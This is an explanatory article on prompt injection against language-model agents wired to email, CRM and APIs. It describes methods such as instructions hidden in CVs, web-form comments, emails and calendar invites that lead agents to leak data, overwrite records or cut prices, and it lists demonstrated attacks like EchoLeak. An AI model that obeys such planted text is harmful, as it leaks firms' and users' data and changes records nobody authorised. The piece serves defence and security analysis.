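# Informational and Operational Impact When Language Models Can Use Email, CRM and APIs

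## How a language model comes to send messages and change records

A large language model is a program that takes text as input and produces only text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It can write an email to a customer but cannot send it, and it can write that a refund has gone through when no money has moved.

Businesses use language models to send email and issue refunds. A developer connects the model to the firm's other systems through an ordinary program, called the application. When the model's output contains a request in an agreed format, the application carries out the requested operation. Developers call such operations tools, and typical examples are "send email" and "update record". An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing tools and receiving their results until a task is done.

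Most of the systems a language model connects to are familiar, such as email. Customer relationship management (CRM) software stores a firm's contacts, deals and support cases. An application programming interface (API) is the set of requests that one program accepts from another, and almost any business system has one.

Manipulating a language model can do more harm when the model is connected to email, a CRM or APIs. Someone who tricks a chatbot without tools can extract a secret or plant a falsehood, which is an informational impact. Tricking an agent can also have an operational impact, because the agent may send a message, change a record or make a payment that no authorized person wanted.

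### One tool call from start to finish

Suppose a customer writes to an online shop to say she has moved and wants her parcel sent to her new address. The shop's agent has three tools, for looking up a customer, updating a customer's record and sending an email.

Before the model produces anything, the application supplies a description of each tool, giving its name, a plain-language note on when to use it, and a list of the arguments it takes. For the update tool, these arguments might be a customer number, the field to change and the new value. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*, OpenAI's software inserts these descriptions into the system message, the text that holds the developer's standing instructions. The model receives only the description of a tool, while the code that runs it stays with the application.

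The model then outputs a structured request containing the tool's name and the arguments, in this case customer 4417, delivery address, and the new street and town. By default, the model determines whether to call a tool, which one and how many times. OpenAI also offers a strict setting that forces the arguments to fit the declared format, but a request to change the wrong customer's address can still fit that format.

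The application then inspects and validates the request before executing anything, as described in Aalto University's course page *Function Calling and Tool Schemas*, though how much it validates depends on the developer's code. It then attaches a credential, such as a secret key or an access token, which the CRM accepts as proof that the caller has permission. In a typical design the model never sees this credential. The developer decides whether the credential belongs to the employee using the agent or to a shared department account, and that decision determines which records the call can reach.

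With the credential attached, the application calls the CRM's API and the address changes. Before this call, the model and the application have only exchanged text. Anthropic's equivalent guide for its Claude models, *How tool use works*, states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The CRM checks the credential and the format of the call but has no access to the conversation behind the request, so it would treat a change engineered by a stranger exactly like the one this customer wanted.

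The CRM then returns a result, such as a confirmation or an error code. The application adds this result to the conversation and sends the original messages, the request and the result back to the model. The model may respond with another request, here for a confirmation email, or with a closing reply. Anthropic describes the cycle as a loop that repeats as long as the model's responses end in a tool request. The loop can run without a person unless a developer builds in a step where someone approves the call.

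Some tools run outside the application. When a developer enables Anthropic's web search or page-fetching tools, Anthropic's servers run them, and the model may make several searches before the application receives anything. By then, text from the open web has already entered the model's input.

Agents differ in how much they do unsupervised. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) sets out a scale from level 0, a single fixed response, to level 4, where a system plans, acts and learns continuously. It rates the risk as moderate at level 2, where a system uses tools under preset logic, and high at level 3, where the system plans and acts with little oversight. The shop's agent could be at either of these two levels, depending on whether the developer scripted the order of steps or left it to the model.

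### Reading and writing

Tools divide roughly into those that fetch information and those that change something, and most business connections offer both. Modular's *Function calling*, another developer guide, makes the same distinction between tools that read from APIs or databases and tools that "change state or trigger work".

| Connection | Reading | Writing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Email | Search a mailbox, open messages and attachments | Send, reply, forward, delete, set a forwarding rule |
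| CRM | Look up contacts, deals and support cases | Edit a contact, close a case, merge or delete records |
| Other APIs | Check stock, an account balance or a shipment | Issue a refund, place an order, start a workflow |

An agent often needs only one of the two columns. Citadelo, a security firm, gives an example in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, its summary of the risk list from the software-security foundation OWASP. A tool that summarises email has to read mail, with the permissions of the person who asked. If it can also send mail by itself, it has what OWASP calls excessive agency, which means more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task requires.

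The table's columns overlap. A tool that fetches a web page has to send the page's address to a server, and that address can contain data from the conversation. So a tool that changes no records can still send information outside the firm.

### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those from its developer or user. OWASP still ranks it first among the risks of language-model applications, although few incidents have been recorded, according to the headline of Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Citadelo attributes the top ranking to expert opinion.

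In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the person using the system. A customer in the shop's chat window might try to get the agent to issue a refund that the shop's rules forbid. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, notes in its taxonomy of attacks on AI that an attacker can use direct prompt injection to manipulate an agent's tool use and API calls as well as its answers.

An attacker can carry out indirect prompt injection without access to the agent, by putting instructions somewhere the agent will later read them, such as a web page, a document or an email. The agent's user has done nothing wrong but, as NIST points out, is in many cases the one harmed. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruitment system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in a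 CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may treat that line as part of its instructions.

This works because of how the input reaches the model. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *AgentSecBench*, write the trusted instructions as *I*<sub>T</sub> and the untrusted content as *O*<sub>U</sub>. The model receives

*z* = concat(*I*<sub>T</sub>, *O*<sub>U</sub>),

a single sequence with the two joined end to end. The model computes each new token from that whole sequence, weighting the earlier tokens by a mechanism called attention. A developer can put markers around the untrusted part, but the markers are only more tokens in the sequence. Nothing in the arithmetic forces the influence of the untrusted part to zero.

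NIST likens prompt injection to SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. In both cases, data and instructions share a channel. David C thinks the comparison is dangerous because SQL injection can be prevented. Programmers can use parameterised queries, which send the user's text to the database separately so the database never interprets it as a command. Language models have no equivalent, because they only predict the next token and make no internal distinction between data and instructions. NIST's taxonomy reports that current models remain highly vulnerable to direct prompt injection, and it describes designing systems on the assumption that a model exposed to malicious actors can and will produce malicious output.

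Developers of current language models label each part of the input with a role tag, which marks it as coming from the system, the user, the model itself or a tool. Companies train the models to rank these roles and to treat tool output as information, never as instructions. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether the tags affect how a model represents text internally. They wrapped the same passages of ordinary web text in each of five role tags, then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the tag from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were identical, the probe could learn only from differences in the activations caused by the tags.

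The researchers then ran the probe over a short conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The model's own reasoning scored 85% as reasoning with the correct tags, 83% with all the tags removed, and 85% with the entire conversation tagged as the user's words. The style of the text affected the score more than the tags did. The same measure also predicted whether attacks would succeed. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send data out, the success rate rose from 2% where the probe measured the least confusion to 70% where it measured the most.

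Training does help. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) credits Wallace and colleagues with showing that models trained on a ranking of instructions are better at resisting conflicting orders from less trusted sources. Ye and colleagues reply that a resistant model may be registering that the text came from a tool, which would protect it against any wording, or may have learned to recognise familiar attacks, which would not protect it against new ones. They suspect the second, because skilled human testers routinely break models that score almost perfectly on standard benchmarks.

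A model may well ignore most of the planted instructions it meets, but that doesn't guarantee it will ignore the next one. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) also finds that delimiters, role labels and written warnings are useful engineering practices but don't create a hard security boundary. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents security duality*, call the underlying failure "instruction boundary collapse". David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy", after the confused deputy, an old term for a program tricked into using its legitimate authority by someone who lacks that authority.

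### How strangers' text gets into business systems

Businesses have to accept messages from strangers, which makes indirect injection a bigger problem than it would be if agents read only what colleagues had written. Alpay and Alpay list email, tickets, web pages and documents among the external content that agents routinely retrieve.

Anyone who knows or guesses an email address can send text to its inbox, and an agent that sorts or summarises the mail will read it. Kayssel's *Prompt Injection*, a security newsletter, describes EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a firm's mail and files. One crafted email was enough to make Copilot leak data from the company's SharePoint files and Teams workspace without the recipient clicking on anything. Ye and colleagues cite a 2025 demonstration by Nassi and others in which a calendar invitation sent by email let attackers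 locate a target, extract data and turn on a boiler.

The same text also arrives through support cases. Many help desks automatically turn each message to the support address into a case, with the sender's words as the description and any attachments included. An agent that drafts replies or assigns cases has to read those words to do its job.

Public web forms are even easier for an attacker to use. A "contact us" or "request a demo" form usually needs no account, and submissions often go straight into the CRM, which creates a new contact and stores whatever the visitor typed in the comments box. When a salesperson later asks the agent to summarise the week's new enquiries, the agent receives the visitor's text as a tool result from the firm's own CRM. The result is correctly labelled as coming from the CRM, but the label does not identify who filled in the field. The attacker does not need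 access to the agent or any knowledge of who will ask the question.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists have long sorted possible harm into losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability. NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004) defines confidentiality as preserving authorised restrictions on who may access or disclose information. An office loses it when an agent emails the salary list outside the firm. Integrity means guarding information against improper modification or destruction. It is lost when an agent replaces a supplier's bank details with someone else's and the next payment goes to the wrong account. Availability means timely and reliable access to and use of information. A support team loses it if an agent deletes the queue of open cases.

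NIST's 2025 taxonomy extends these headings to generative AI, replacing confidentiality with privacy and broadening integrity violations to include any attack that makes the system produce output to suit the attacker. A false summary of a supplier's account would count, even if the account itself still holds the right bank details.

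## What separates informational from operational impact

NIST's broadened integrity category covers both a false summary of a supplier's account and a change to the account itself. A clerk who doubts the summary can find the mistake by checking the account. But if an agent has changed the bank details in the account, she will see only the wrong details there.

### The two definitions

Let *s* be the state of the systems outside the conversation. It includes the messages in each mailbox, the fields of each CRM record, account balances, open cases, and anything the agent has saved for later sessions. An observer is anyone who learns about *s* by looking at the records or asking the agent.

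Impact is *informational* when an observer learns something about the state *s* that they have no permission to know, or comes to believe something false about it. Impact is *operational* when *s* changes to *s′*, people rely on the part that changed, and nobody entitled to make that change wanted it.

Security researchers usually define a leak by comparing two possible states, such as two that differ only in a customer's account number. If an outsider with no right to the number can tell from the agent's behaviour which state is real, the agent has leaked something about it. The strictest rule, noninterference, forbids any such leak. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) finds this too strict for useful agents, since an assistant that answers meeting requests with its user's free hours discloses private data by design. The paper instead compares the agent with a reference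 agent, which follows the same plan under the same controls but has a model that never obeys untrusted text. A leak is then anything an attacker can learn from the real agent but could never learn from the reference agent.

In one of Dongol's examples, Alice has authorised her agent to send her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. An attacker emails the agent an instruction to send the calendar, without asking for a meeting, and the agent obeys. A genuine request would have revealed the same calendar, so Dongol counts no leak. If the attacker also gets the agent to include a private reset code in the reply, that is a leak, because no meeting request would have produced the code. The informational definition gives the same verdicts. Under the operational definition, sending the calendar still has some impact, because the agent sent a message in Alice's name that she had not authorised,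 though she may not care much.

The part of the definition about false beliefs covers only false beliefs about *s*. A clerk who reads altered bank details in the CRM has an accurate view of *s*, because she sees exactly what the record contains, but the record is wrong about the world. The impact is operational because the record changed, even though the change misleads her as much as a false summary would.

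The word "entitled" is needed to cover direct prompt injection, in which the user is the attacker. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes security violations as "mis-executions", in which an attack makes the effects of an agent's actions depart from what the user intended. That description works when the user is innocent. But a customer who talks a shop's agent into a forbidden refund gets what she intended, and the refund is still operational impact because nobody with the authority to grant it wanted to.

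Neither definition requires an attacker. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* (2025) lists both injected instructions and output the model invented as triggers for damaging actions. If the shop's agent makes up a customer number and overwrites a stranger's address, the impact is the same as if someone had planted the number.

Both definitions require that something actually happened. Alpay and Alpay's tests treat disclosing a secret and choosing a forbidden action as separate violations, and record the second as soon as the model names the action. If the application then refuses to run it, *s* has not changed and there is no operational impact. An agent can also be wrong about what it did. *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built on ten open-source agent applications, looks for evidence that private data reached someone without permission to have it, rather than taking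 the agent's word that it leaked the data. It also checks changes to records in the application itself.

### Why reliance is part of the definition

Without the condition about reliance, nearly every use of a tool would count as operational impact. When an agent looks up a customer, the CRM typically adds a line to its access log, which changes *s*. This counts as modification under Kenneth Biba's definition in *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (MITRE, 1977), which says that someone modifies information if a later observation of it differs from earlier ones.

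The same difficulty arose in writing the rules for requesting web pages. *12.2 Safe Methods*, in Connected: Internet Encyclopedia, sets out the convention that GET and HEAD requests should only retrieve information. It acknowledges that a server may produce side effects anyway, but says users are not accountable for side effects they did not request.

That reasoning protects an honest user, but an attacker may request a lookup for its side effect. Opening an email often marks it as read, and an employee who works through unread mail will then miss it. Some APIs charge for each call, so a thousand pointless lookups produce a bill. Both impacts are operational because a read tool has changed something the firm relies on. An extra line in a log that nobody consults does not count as operational impact, so whether a change matters depends partly on the firm.

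### Hard cases

When an agent emails a firm's customer list to an outsider, the impact is both informational and operational. The outsider learns confidential information, and the agent has sent an email that no authorized person wanted to send. InjecAgent sorts attacks into direct harm and data stealing, so this attack would have to go under one heading or the other. Most of the harm here is informational. Zhou and colleagues test a similar attack on a shop, in which the attacker tries to make a buyer's agent email a customer's account and order details to a seller. They judge success by whether real customer data appears in the outgoing email.

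An agent can leak the same data without sending an email. In another of Dongol's examples, an agent with a page-fetching tool summarises a message for Alice, and an instruction in the message makes it request a web address containing her account number. The attacker then reads the number in his server's logs. This leak is purely informational because nothing that Alice or her bank relies on has changed, although the attacker gains as much as he would from an email.

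Stealing a password has an informational impact. If the thief later logs in and changes a delivery address, that second step has an operational impact, and the agent takes no part in it. *MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a study of malicious tools for agents, places both steps under confidentiality, even though the misuse it describes can exhaust a quota, run up costs or disrupt a service. Separating the steps draws attention to secrets that are valuable only because of the changes they authorise. For example, an agent that can only read a mailbox can still disclose a reset code that arrives there, which the attacker then uses to make the change himself.

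An instruction saved in an agent's memory is harder to classify. At first nobody reads it and no customer record changes. Hu and colleagues class the poisoning of an agent's memory as an attack on integrity, since the agent depends on that data. The operational definition turns on whether people rely on the data, and they do so indirectly, because they rely on an agent that acts on what it has stored. The impact is therefore operational from the moment the agent saves the instruction, even if damage comes later or never. In 1977, Biba called this an indirect threat, in which a program works from data that a malicious program supplied earlier, and he noted that blocking it requires knowing where the data came from and by what path. Memory can also cause leaks. Qu and colleagues give the example of a private budget that is retrieved in one user's session and later appears in a reply to someone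 else.

The mere arrival of an attacker's email does not count as operational impact, even though the email is saved text that will influence the agent. The owner of a public mailbox has agreed to let strangers put messages in it, but not to let them write to the agent's memory.

A person may also have to act before the agent's output changes anything. OWASP suggests that users review each email an agent drafts and press send themselves. Suppose a planted instruction leads the agent to draft a payment request with the attacker's account number in place of a supplier's. The user asked for a draft, so saving one does no harm in itself. The informational impact is her false belief that the number matches the supplier's record. If she sends the draft and the accounts department pays, the payment is operational impact, because everyone with authority over it meant to pay the supplier. The attack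 doesn't require the agent to have permission to send email, because the user sends the draft with her own.

Approving a change therefore shows that a person wants it only if they know what the change is. Dongol describes a case where even an attentive user doesn't know. Alice approves a reply, but her approval permits the next use of the send tool, whatever it sends. If the agent obeys a planted instruction after she approves and before her reply goes out, it uses her approval to send her private data to the attacker. Her own reply is then never sent, because the approval has already been used.

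### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A chatbot without tools can also cost its owner money. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It answered that a passenger could claim the reduced rate up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket, even after travelling. The answer linked to a page on the same site that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt booked two flights, applied for the reduction within a week, and then tried unsuccessfully for months to get it.

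In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims body, rejected the airline's argument that it was not liable for what its chatbot told people. The tribunal member described the chatbot as "still just a part of Air Canada's website". The tribunal awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

The Civil Resolution Tribunal found that Air Canada had committed negligent misrepresentation, meaning that it failed to take reasonable care over the accuracy of a statement, and someone reasonably relied on the statement and lost money. The tribunal did not find that the chatbot had made a contract. Business Law Today points out that this was not a court decision, and Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, treats it as an incremental step from earlier law on companies' liability for pre-programmed tools.

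The impact was informational. No attacker was involved, the chatbot changed no record, and the airline's policy stayed the same, but a customer came to believe something false about it. The bookings did change *s*, but Moffatt knew which flights they were for and what they cost, and was mistaken only about a later refund, which was a reason for booking. The user who sends a payment request without knowing whose account it names, by contrast, misunderstands the change itself. Some cases will fall between the two.

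With a refund tool, the same error could have had an operational impact. The chatbot might have paid the difference on request, against the airline's policy, and Air Canada would have learned of the payment from its accounts. Instead, Air Canada paid only after a tribunal had read both sides' submissions, fifteen months after the first conversation.

### From planted text to a changed record

The case for treating tools as a new kind of danger rests on a short argument.

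1. An attacker's text can steer the model.
2. The application carries out what the model requests.
3. The receiving system checks the credential on a request and not whose wish lies behind it.
4. So the attacker can cause any change the credential permits.

It is well established that text can steer the model, but the probability that it will may be high or low. Zhou and colleagues ran four automated attack services against their applications and confirmed success rates between 21.0% and 25.4%. Together the services succeeded in 18 of 46 scenarios. The agents may still be vulnerable in the other 28, since a test can fail because the service could not produce a good attack. Dongol avoids the question of rates by assuming the worst case, in which the attacker chooses which text the model obeys and when.

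Alpay and Alpay show how such probabilities combine. Let *q* be the probability that a defence leaves the forbidden material where the model can read it. Let *p*<sub>open</sub> be the probability of a forbidden request when the material is visible, and *p*<sub>closed</sub> the probability when it is not. The overall probability that the model makes a forbidden request is

*R* = *q* · *p*<sub>open</sub> + (1 − *q*) · *p*<sub>closed</sub>.

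If the application then checks each request and misses at most a share *r* of the forbidden ones, the probability that a forbidden action goes ahead is at most *r* · *R*. A defence that only puts markers around untrusted text removes nothing, so *q* = 1 and everything depends on how the model behaves. With invented values of 20% for *p*<sub>open</sub> and 10% for *r*, an attempt then succeeds at most 2% of the time. At 2%, an attacker who sends a hundred emails has about an 87% chance of at least one success if the attempts are independent. Copies of one email probably aren't independent, but an attacker can vary the wording.

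The developer decides whether the application carries out what the model requests. In Dongol's framework, every call passes through a separate program, the monitor, which can refuse it. One version withdraws the page-fetching tool as soon as the agent reads untrusted text, so the model can still request the attacker's web address, but the application doesn't fetch it. Dongol proves that permanently withdrawing every tool an injection could call, starting at the first untrusted read, prevents any leak beyond those of the reference agent. The proof assumes that each injection makes a single call and that when the model obeys does not depend on secrets or on the monitor's answers. The premise holds in full for an application that runs every well-formed request, because it has no such protection.

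The claim about credentials is nearly always true as worded, and the shop's CRM is a typical case. But a receiving system can apply other rules, such as refusing refunds above a fixed amount or requiring a second person to approve a change of bank details. OWASP recommends handling authorisation in these systems instead of leaving it to the model. A refund limit reduces the damage a misdirected request can do, although it doesn't show who wanted the refund.

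The conclusion is also too strong because a credential can permit more than the tools expose. OWASP describes a tool that is meant only to read a database but connects through an account that can also update, insert and delete data. If the tool runs one fixed query, the model cannot request a deletion. If it accepts any database command the model writes, an attacker could use all of the account's permissions. More accurately, an attacker can, with some probability, cause any change the credential permits, provided that the tools can express it, the application does not refuse it, and the receiving system's rules allow it.

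The argument also leaves out attacks that involve no forbidden request. Qu and colleagues call these judgment manipulation. Write *J*(*q*, *d*) for the agent's decision on a request *q* (here the user's question, no longer a probability) after reading material *d*, and let *δ* be text that has no bearing on the right answer, such as a boast inserted into a paper under review. A sound agent would satisfy

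*J*(*q*, *d* ⊕ *δ*) = *J*(*q*, *d*),

where *d* ⊕ *δ* is the material with the boast added. When a reviewing agent gives the boastful paper a better assessment, every tool call is one the user asked for, and a monitor has nothing to refuse. The editor simply gets a false view of the paper. Slanted product reviews can likewise lead a shopping agent to buy poor goods. That purchase is operational impact if it breaks the user's instructions, say by exceeding a budget. If she asked only for "a good kettle", it is much less clear that she did not want this one.

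### Secrecy first, or correct records first

Computer security began with the informational side. In *Secure Computer Systems*, Bell and LaPadula (1973) set out a mathematical model of computers holding classified files and defined a compromise as unauthorised access to information. In their model, each running program has a clearance, each file has a classification, and both have need-to-know categories. The computer is in a compromised state if any program has access to a file classified above its clearance or to one with a category the program lacks. Their main theorem is that a system that starts secure and never grants such access stays secure. McLean later objected, in *A Comment on the "Basic Security Theorem" of Bell and LaPadula*, that one can prove the same theorem for models that are obviously not secure.

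Bell and LaPadula's report mentions the integrity of information once, near the end, among matters of reliability. Under the fuller rules that Biba attributes to the security models of the time, a program may read a file only if the file's level is no higher than its own, and may modify a file only if the file's level is no lower than its own. These rules keep secrets from flowing downwards, but they neglect integrity, so they let an unclassified program overwrite a top-secret file because doing so reveals nothing.

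Dongol's criterion, half a century later, has a similar boundary. It covers leaks but explicitly excludes hijacking, in which an injection makes an agent act without disclosing anything. If a planted instruction makes an agent delete every open support case but send nothing out, the criterion does not count that as a leak. An agent can therefore pass a rigorous test for informational impact and still be vulnerable to operational impact.

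Biba's report addressed the missing half. He gave programs and files a second set of levels, for integrity, according to the damage that improper modification could do. One of his policies, the low-water mark, could almost describe an agent reading its mail. Write *L*(*p*) for the integrity level of a program *p* and *L*(*o*) for that of an object *o*, such as a file. After *p* reads *o*, its level becomes

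*L′*(*p*) = min{*L*(*p*), *L*(*o*)},

and it may modify an object only if the object's level is no higher than its own. An agent might start at the level of the employee it works for. Once it reads a comment that a stranger typed into a web form, it drops to the stranger's level and can no longer edit customer records. Biba proved that under this policy no chain of reads and writes, however long, carries information from a low-integrity object to a higher one.

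He also admitted that the policy has "rather disagreeable behavior". A program can lose the ability to modify files it needs for its own work, and the only remedy is to restart it. Dongol's rule of withdrawing tools has the same drawback, since an agent that must answer an email after reading it cannot do so once the send tool is withdrawn. The shop's agent has to change records in response to messages from the public, so a strict version of either rule would stop it from working at all.

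Clark and Wilson made the argument for business in 1987, in a paper comparing military and commercial security. They held that a firm should let staff change important records only through approved procedures, and should divide sensitive jobs among several people. University of Cambridge's *Commercial Security*, a text on their model, explains that a firm's data represents something real, such as the stock in a warehouse or the money it holds, so staff can check the data by counting the stock. A business is likely to care more about whether this data is accurate than whether some of it leaks. Specialists held a workshop in response to the paper that October, according to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*.

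### Whether operational impact is always worse

Many writers on agents consider action the more serious danger. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) describes indirect injection as particularly dangerous for agents because they act on the world instead of only producing text, and because the effects can persist after the agent has finished.

The older work on integrity supports a weaker claim. Biba wrote that malicious modification of crucial information can, "in some circumstances", matter more than its disclosure. His example was a database of transport routes between American states. Nearly anyone may read it, so a leak does no harm, but a false entry could wreck military supply in an emergency. For data that isn't public, such as a hospital's patient files, disclosure may well matter more than modification. A receptionist can correct a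 wrong phone number in one file, while the release of every file harms thousands of people.

Both kinds of impact can be permanent, so persistence does not separate them either. A firm can often restore an altered field from a backup, but it cannot make an outsider forget a customer list. Some actions are just as final, such as a payment that the recipient has already withdrawn. The severity of an incident depends on which data or records it involves, how many, and whether anyone can repair the damage, none of which can be inferred from knowing that the impact was operational. Clark and Wilson's ranking is a reasonable default for ledgers and stock lists, where an error affects every decision based on them, but a poor one for a file of passwords.

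### Tools also enlarge the disclosure problem

Agents add a new problem of action to the old problem of disclosure. Qu and colleagues come close to claiming that the new problem replaces the old one when they write that the shift from text to action "fundamentally changes the security problem", although two of their own examples are leaks.

According to a slide from a Purdue University course, *Integrity*, a program cannot leak a secret it has not read, but it can introduce bad data without reading anything. An agent therefore needs only write access to change records, but to leak them it needs a way to read the data and a way to send it out. Tools provide both, which helps explain why the risk of disclosure grows along with an agent's ability to act.

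A chatbot without tools can disclose little beyond its instructions, the conversation, any documents the developer has given it, and traces of its training data. An agent that can search a mailbox can also disclose the emails in it. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense* lists local files, stored credentials and internal services among the resources that an agent can often reach but an attacker cannot. An agent also has more ways to send information out. A plain chatbot replies only to the person using it, so an attacker has to be that person or see the reply. In one of Zhou and colleagues' scenarios, an agent on an office platform knows contract details from a private conversation with an administrator, and an ordinary member of a group chat tries to make the agent post those details in the group.

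The attack in Dongol's page-fetching example needs even less access. The agent could look up an account and open a web page, but had no permission to edit a record or send a message. Alice asked for a summary of an email, which doesn't require sending anything to anyone, and the attacker still received her account number.

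## How a manipulated model acts with someone else's permission

In Dongol's example, the attacker obtained Alice's account number through an agent that had her permission to look it up. He had no right to see the number himself, and he never logged in to her bank or her mailbox. This makes the agent a confused deputy, a term that goes back to an incident at an American computing company in about 1977.

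### Hardy's compiler

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a machine can run. Customers could name a file where the compiler would write debugging information. The compiler also collected statistics on which features of the programming language people used. It wrote these to a file in a directory called SYSX, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to any file in that directory.

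SYSX also held Tymshare's billing records, in a file called BILL. A customer learned the file's name and told the compiler to write his debugging information there. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which opened the file because the compiler had a licence for SYSX. The debugging information overwrote Tymshare's billing records.

Hardy explains that the compiler had authority from two sources. The customer's permissions came with his request, and the licence came from Tymshare. The compiler needed the licence only for the statistics, but it had no way to tell the operating system which authority it was using for which file. The operating system therefore checked whether the compiler could write to BILL, but not whether the customer could.

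Hardy shows that the obvious repairs all fail. The compiler could not reject every file outside the customer's directory, because customers had good reasons to put output elsewhere. It could not reject names in SYSX either, because someone with legitimate access to SYSX might want output there. A list of forbidden files would need a new entry whenever Tymshare added a sensitive file. The code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became unsafe when somebody gave the compiler its licence.

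Tymshare's first remedy was a new command that let a program choose one of its two authorities before opening a file. If the compiler chose the customer's authority, a request for BILL would fail. But some programs needed more than two authorities, and the computers had permissions for things other than files. Hardy came to prefer capabilities, which are tokens that identify a resource and also grant permission to use it. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file, and the customer would give it another for the output file. A customer with no capability for BILL could not send output there, even if he knew the file's name.

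### From a compiler to an agent

The shop's agent is in much the same position as the compiler. Customers give it identifiers, such as a customer or order number, and it acts on them with the application's authority. *Can your AI agents be manipulated into sending money*, an article from the payment-security company Eftsure, applies Hardy's term to an agent that can update a supplier's bank details. The permission check passes because the firm meant the agent to have that access.

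The compiler accepted commands only from the customer running it, but an agent also reads text from strangers, and its model may follow instructions in that text. It can therefore be unclear whose instruction the agent is carrying out, as well as whose authority it is using.

Direct prompt injection is close to Hardy's case, because the customer gives the order and the agent carries it out with the firm's authority. In indirect injection, an outsider gives the order, and the agent may have only the authority of the employee using it. Hardy mentions this danger too, as a related problem. A program runs with the authority of the person who runs it, and a Trojan horse, a program with a hidden harmful purpose, exploits that. An agent built with no harmful purpose behaves like a Trojan horse while its model follows instructions in a planted email. Writers on agents now use "confused deputy" for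 both situations.

*Security Like It's 1977* (2026), an article from Semgrep, a company that makes security tools for programmers, recommends capabilities for agents. They would suit the shop well because the application would give the agent a capability for only the logged-in customer's record, so her request to change another customer's address would fail however she worded it.

Capabilities would help less with an agent that sorts a manager's mail, because that agent needs to read the whole mailbox and send replies. The compiler's code fixed the purpose of each capability, so statistics always went to one file and output to another. An agent's model chooses which capability to use each time, and a planted email can influence that choice.

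### The user's own rights or a shared account

A developer can give an agent authority in two main ways. The agent can act with the user's rights, in which case the application obtains an access token for the signed-in employee and the CRM applies that employee's permissions to every call. Or the application can use a service account, which belongs to no individual. The CRM then applies the service account's permissions whoever is asking, and the application must enforce any finer rules about who may see what.

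The choice affects what an attacker stands to gain. Let *P* be the set of actions the agent's credential permits, *T* the set its tools can express, and *A* the set the attacker could carry out without the agent. Then the new actions available to him are at most

(*P* ∩ *T*) \ *A*,

meaning everything in both *P* and *T* that is not already in *A*.

If the attacker is the user and the agent acts with that user's rights, everything in *P* is already in *A*, so the attacker gains nothing. This assumes that the CRM enforces the limits on what the user may do. If the only limit is a sentence in the agent's instructions, the user's rights in the CRM were already too broad.

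If an agent acts with its user's permissions, an attacker who plants text for a finance director's agent to read gets the director's permissions. If the agent uses a service account, the attacker gets the same permissions whether he types to the agent himself or plants text for a colleague's session. A service account for forty salespeople must cover whatever any of them needs, so it usually permits more than most of them could do alone.

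| Agent's credential | Attacker is the user | Attacker plants text for another user's agent | Name the CRM typically logs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User's own rights | Nothing beyond his own rights | The other user's rights | The user, sometimes with the application |
| Service account | The account's rights | The account's rights | The service account |

An agent that acts with its user's rights sometimes has more access than one that uses a service account. For example, an administrator's agent can do far more with her rights than with a service account that only checks stock levels.

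### What each leaves in the logs

Suppose a purchasing manager asks her firm's agent to summarise the week's new enquiries, and a comment planted in one of them makes the agent replace a supplier's bank details. If the agent has her access rights, the CRM will typically record that she made the change. Unless it also records which application made the API call, the entry looks the same as if she had typed the new details herself. An investigator would probably question her first, even though she had only asked for a summary.

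When the agent uses a service account, the entry shows the account's name. The investigator can tell immediately that the agent made the change, but the same name appears on every change the agent has made for anyone in the firm. The entry does not identify the purchasing manager or show what she asked.

Neither entry identifies the stranger who wrote the comment. To find him, the investigator needs the application's records of its conversations, including each tool request and result, which not every developer keeps. She has to match the change at 10:42 to a request in one of those conversations before she can look for the text that prompted it and trace that text to a submission on the public form. The matching is much easier if the application and the CRM store the same reference number for the call.

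She may also have no reason to start looking. Eftsure cites an attack in Azure DevOps, Microsoft's platform for software teams, where the agent acted with a reviewer's permissions. Its behaviour did not immediately look suspicious, because it was using systems it was authorised to use. Harmful changes made through a service account that edits supplier records all day can go unnoticed for the same reason.

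### One route, several effects

In most of the attacks below, text from an outsider steered a model that had legitimate access to a firm's data. The effects differed mainly because the models had different tools.

| Attack | Entry point | Tool | Effect | Demonstration or real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Booking agent, 2025 | Customer's chat | Fetch a reservation | Leaked several customers' card details | Demonstration |
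| Booking agent, 2025 | Customer's chat | Update a reservation | Cut a price from $1,000 to $0 | Demonstration |
| Einstein, 2025 | Support email or public form | Update a contact | Overwrote customers' addresses | Demonstration |
| SalesBleed, 2026 | Public sales form | Query records; reply in Slack | Leaked account data; posted phishing messages | Demonstration |
| EchoLeak, 2025 | Email | Search mail and files | Leaked company data | Demonstration |
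| Invoice fraud, 2026 | Email | Forward an email | No successful forwarding established | Real attack |

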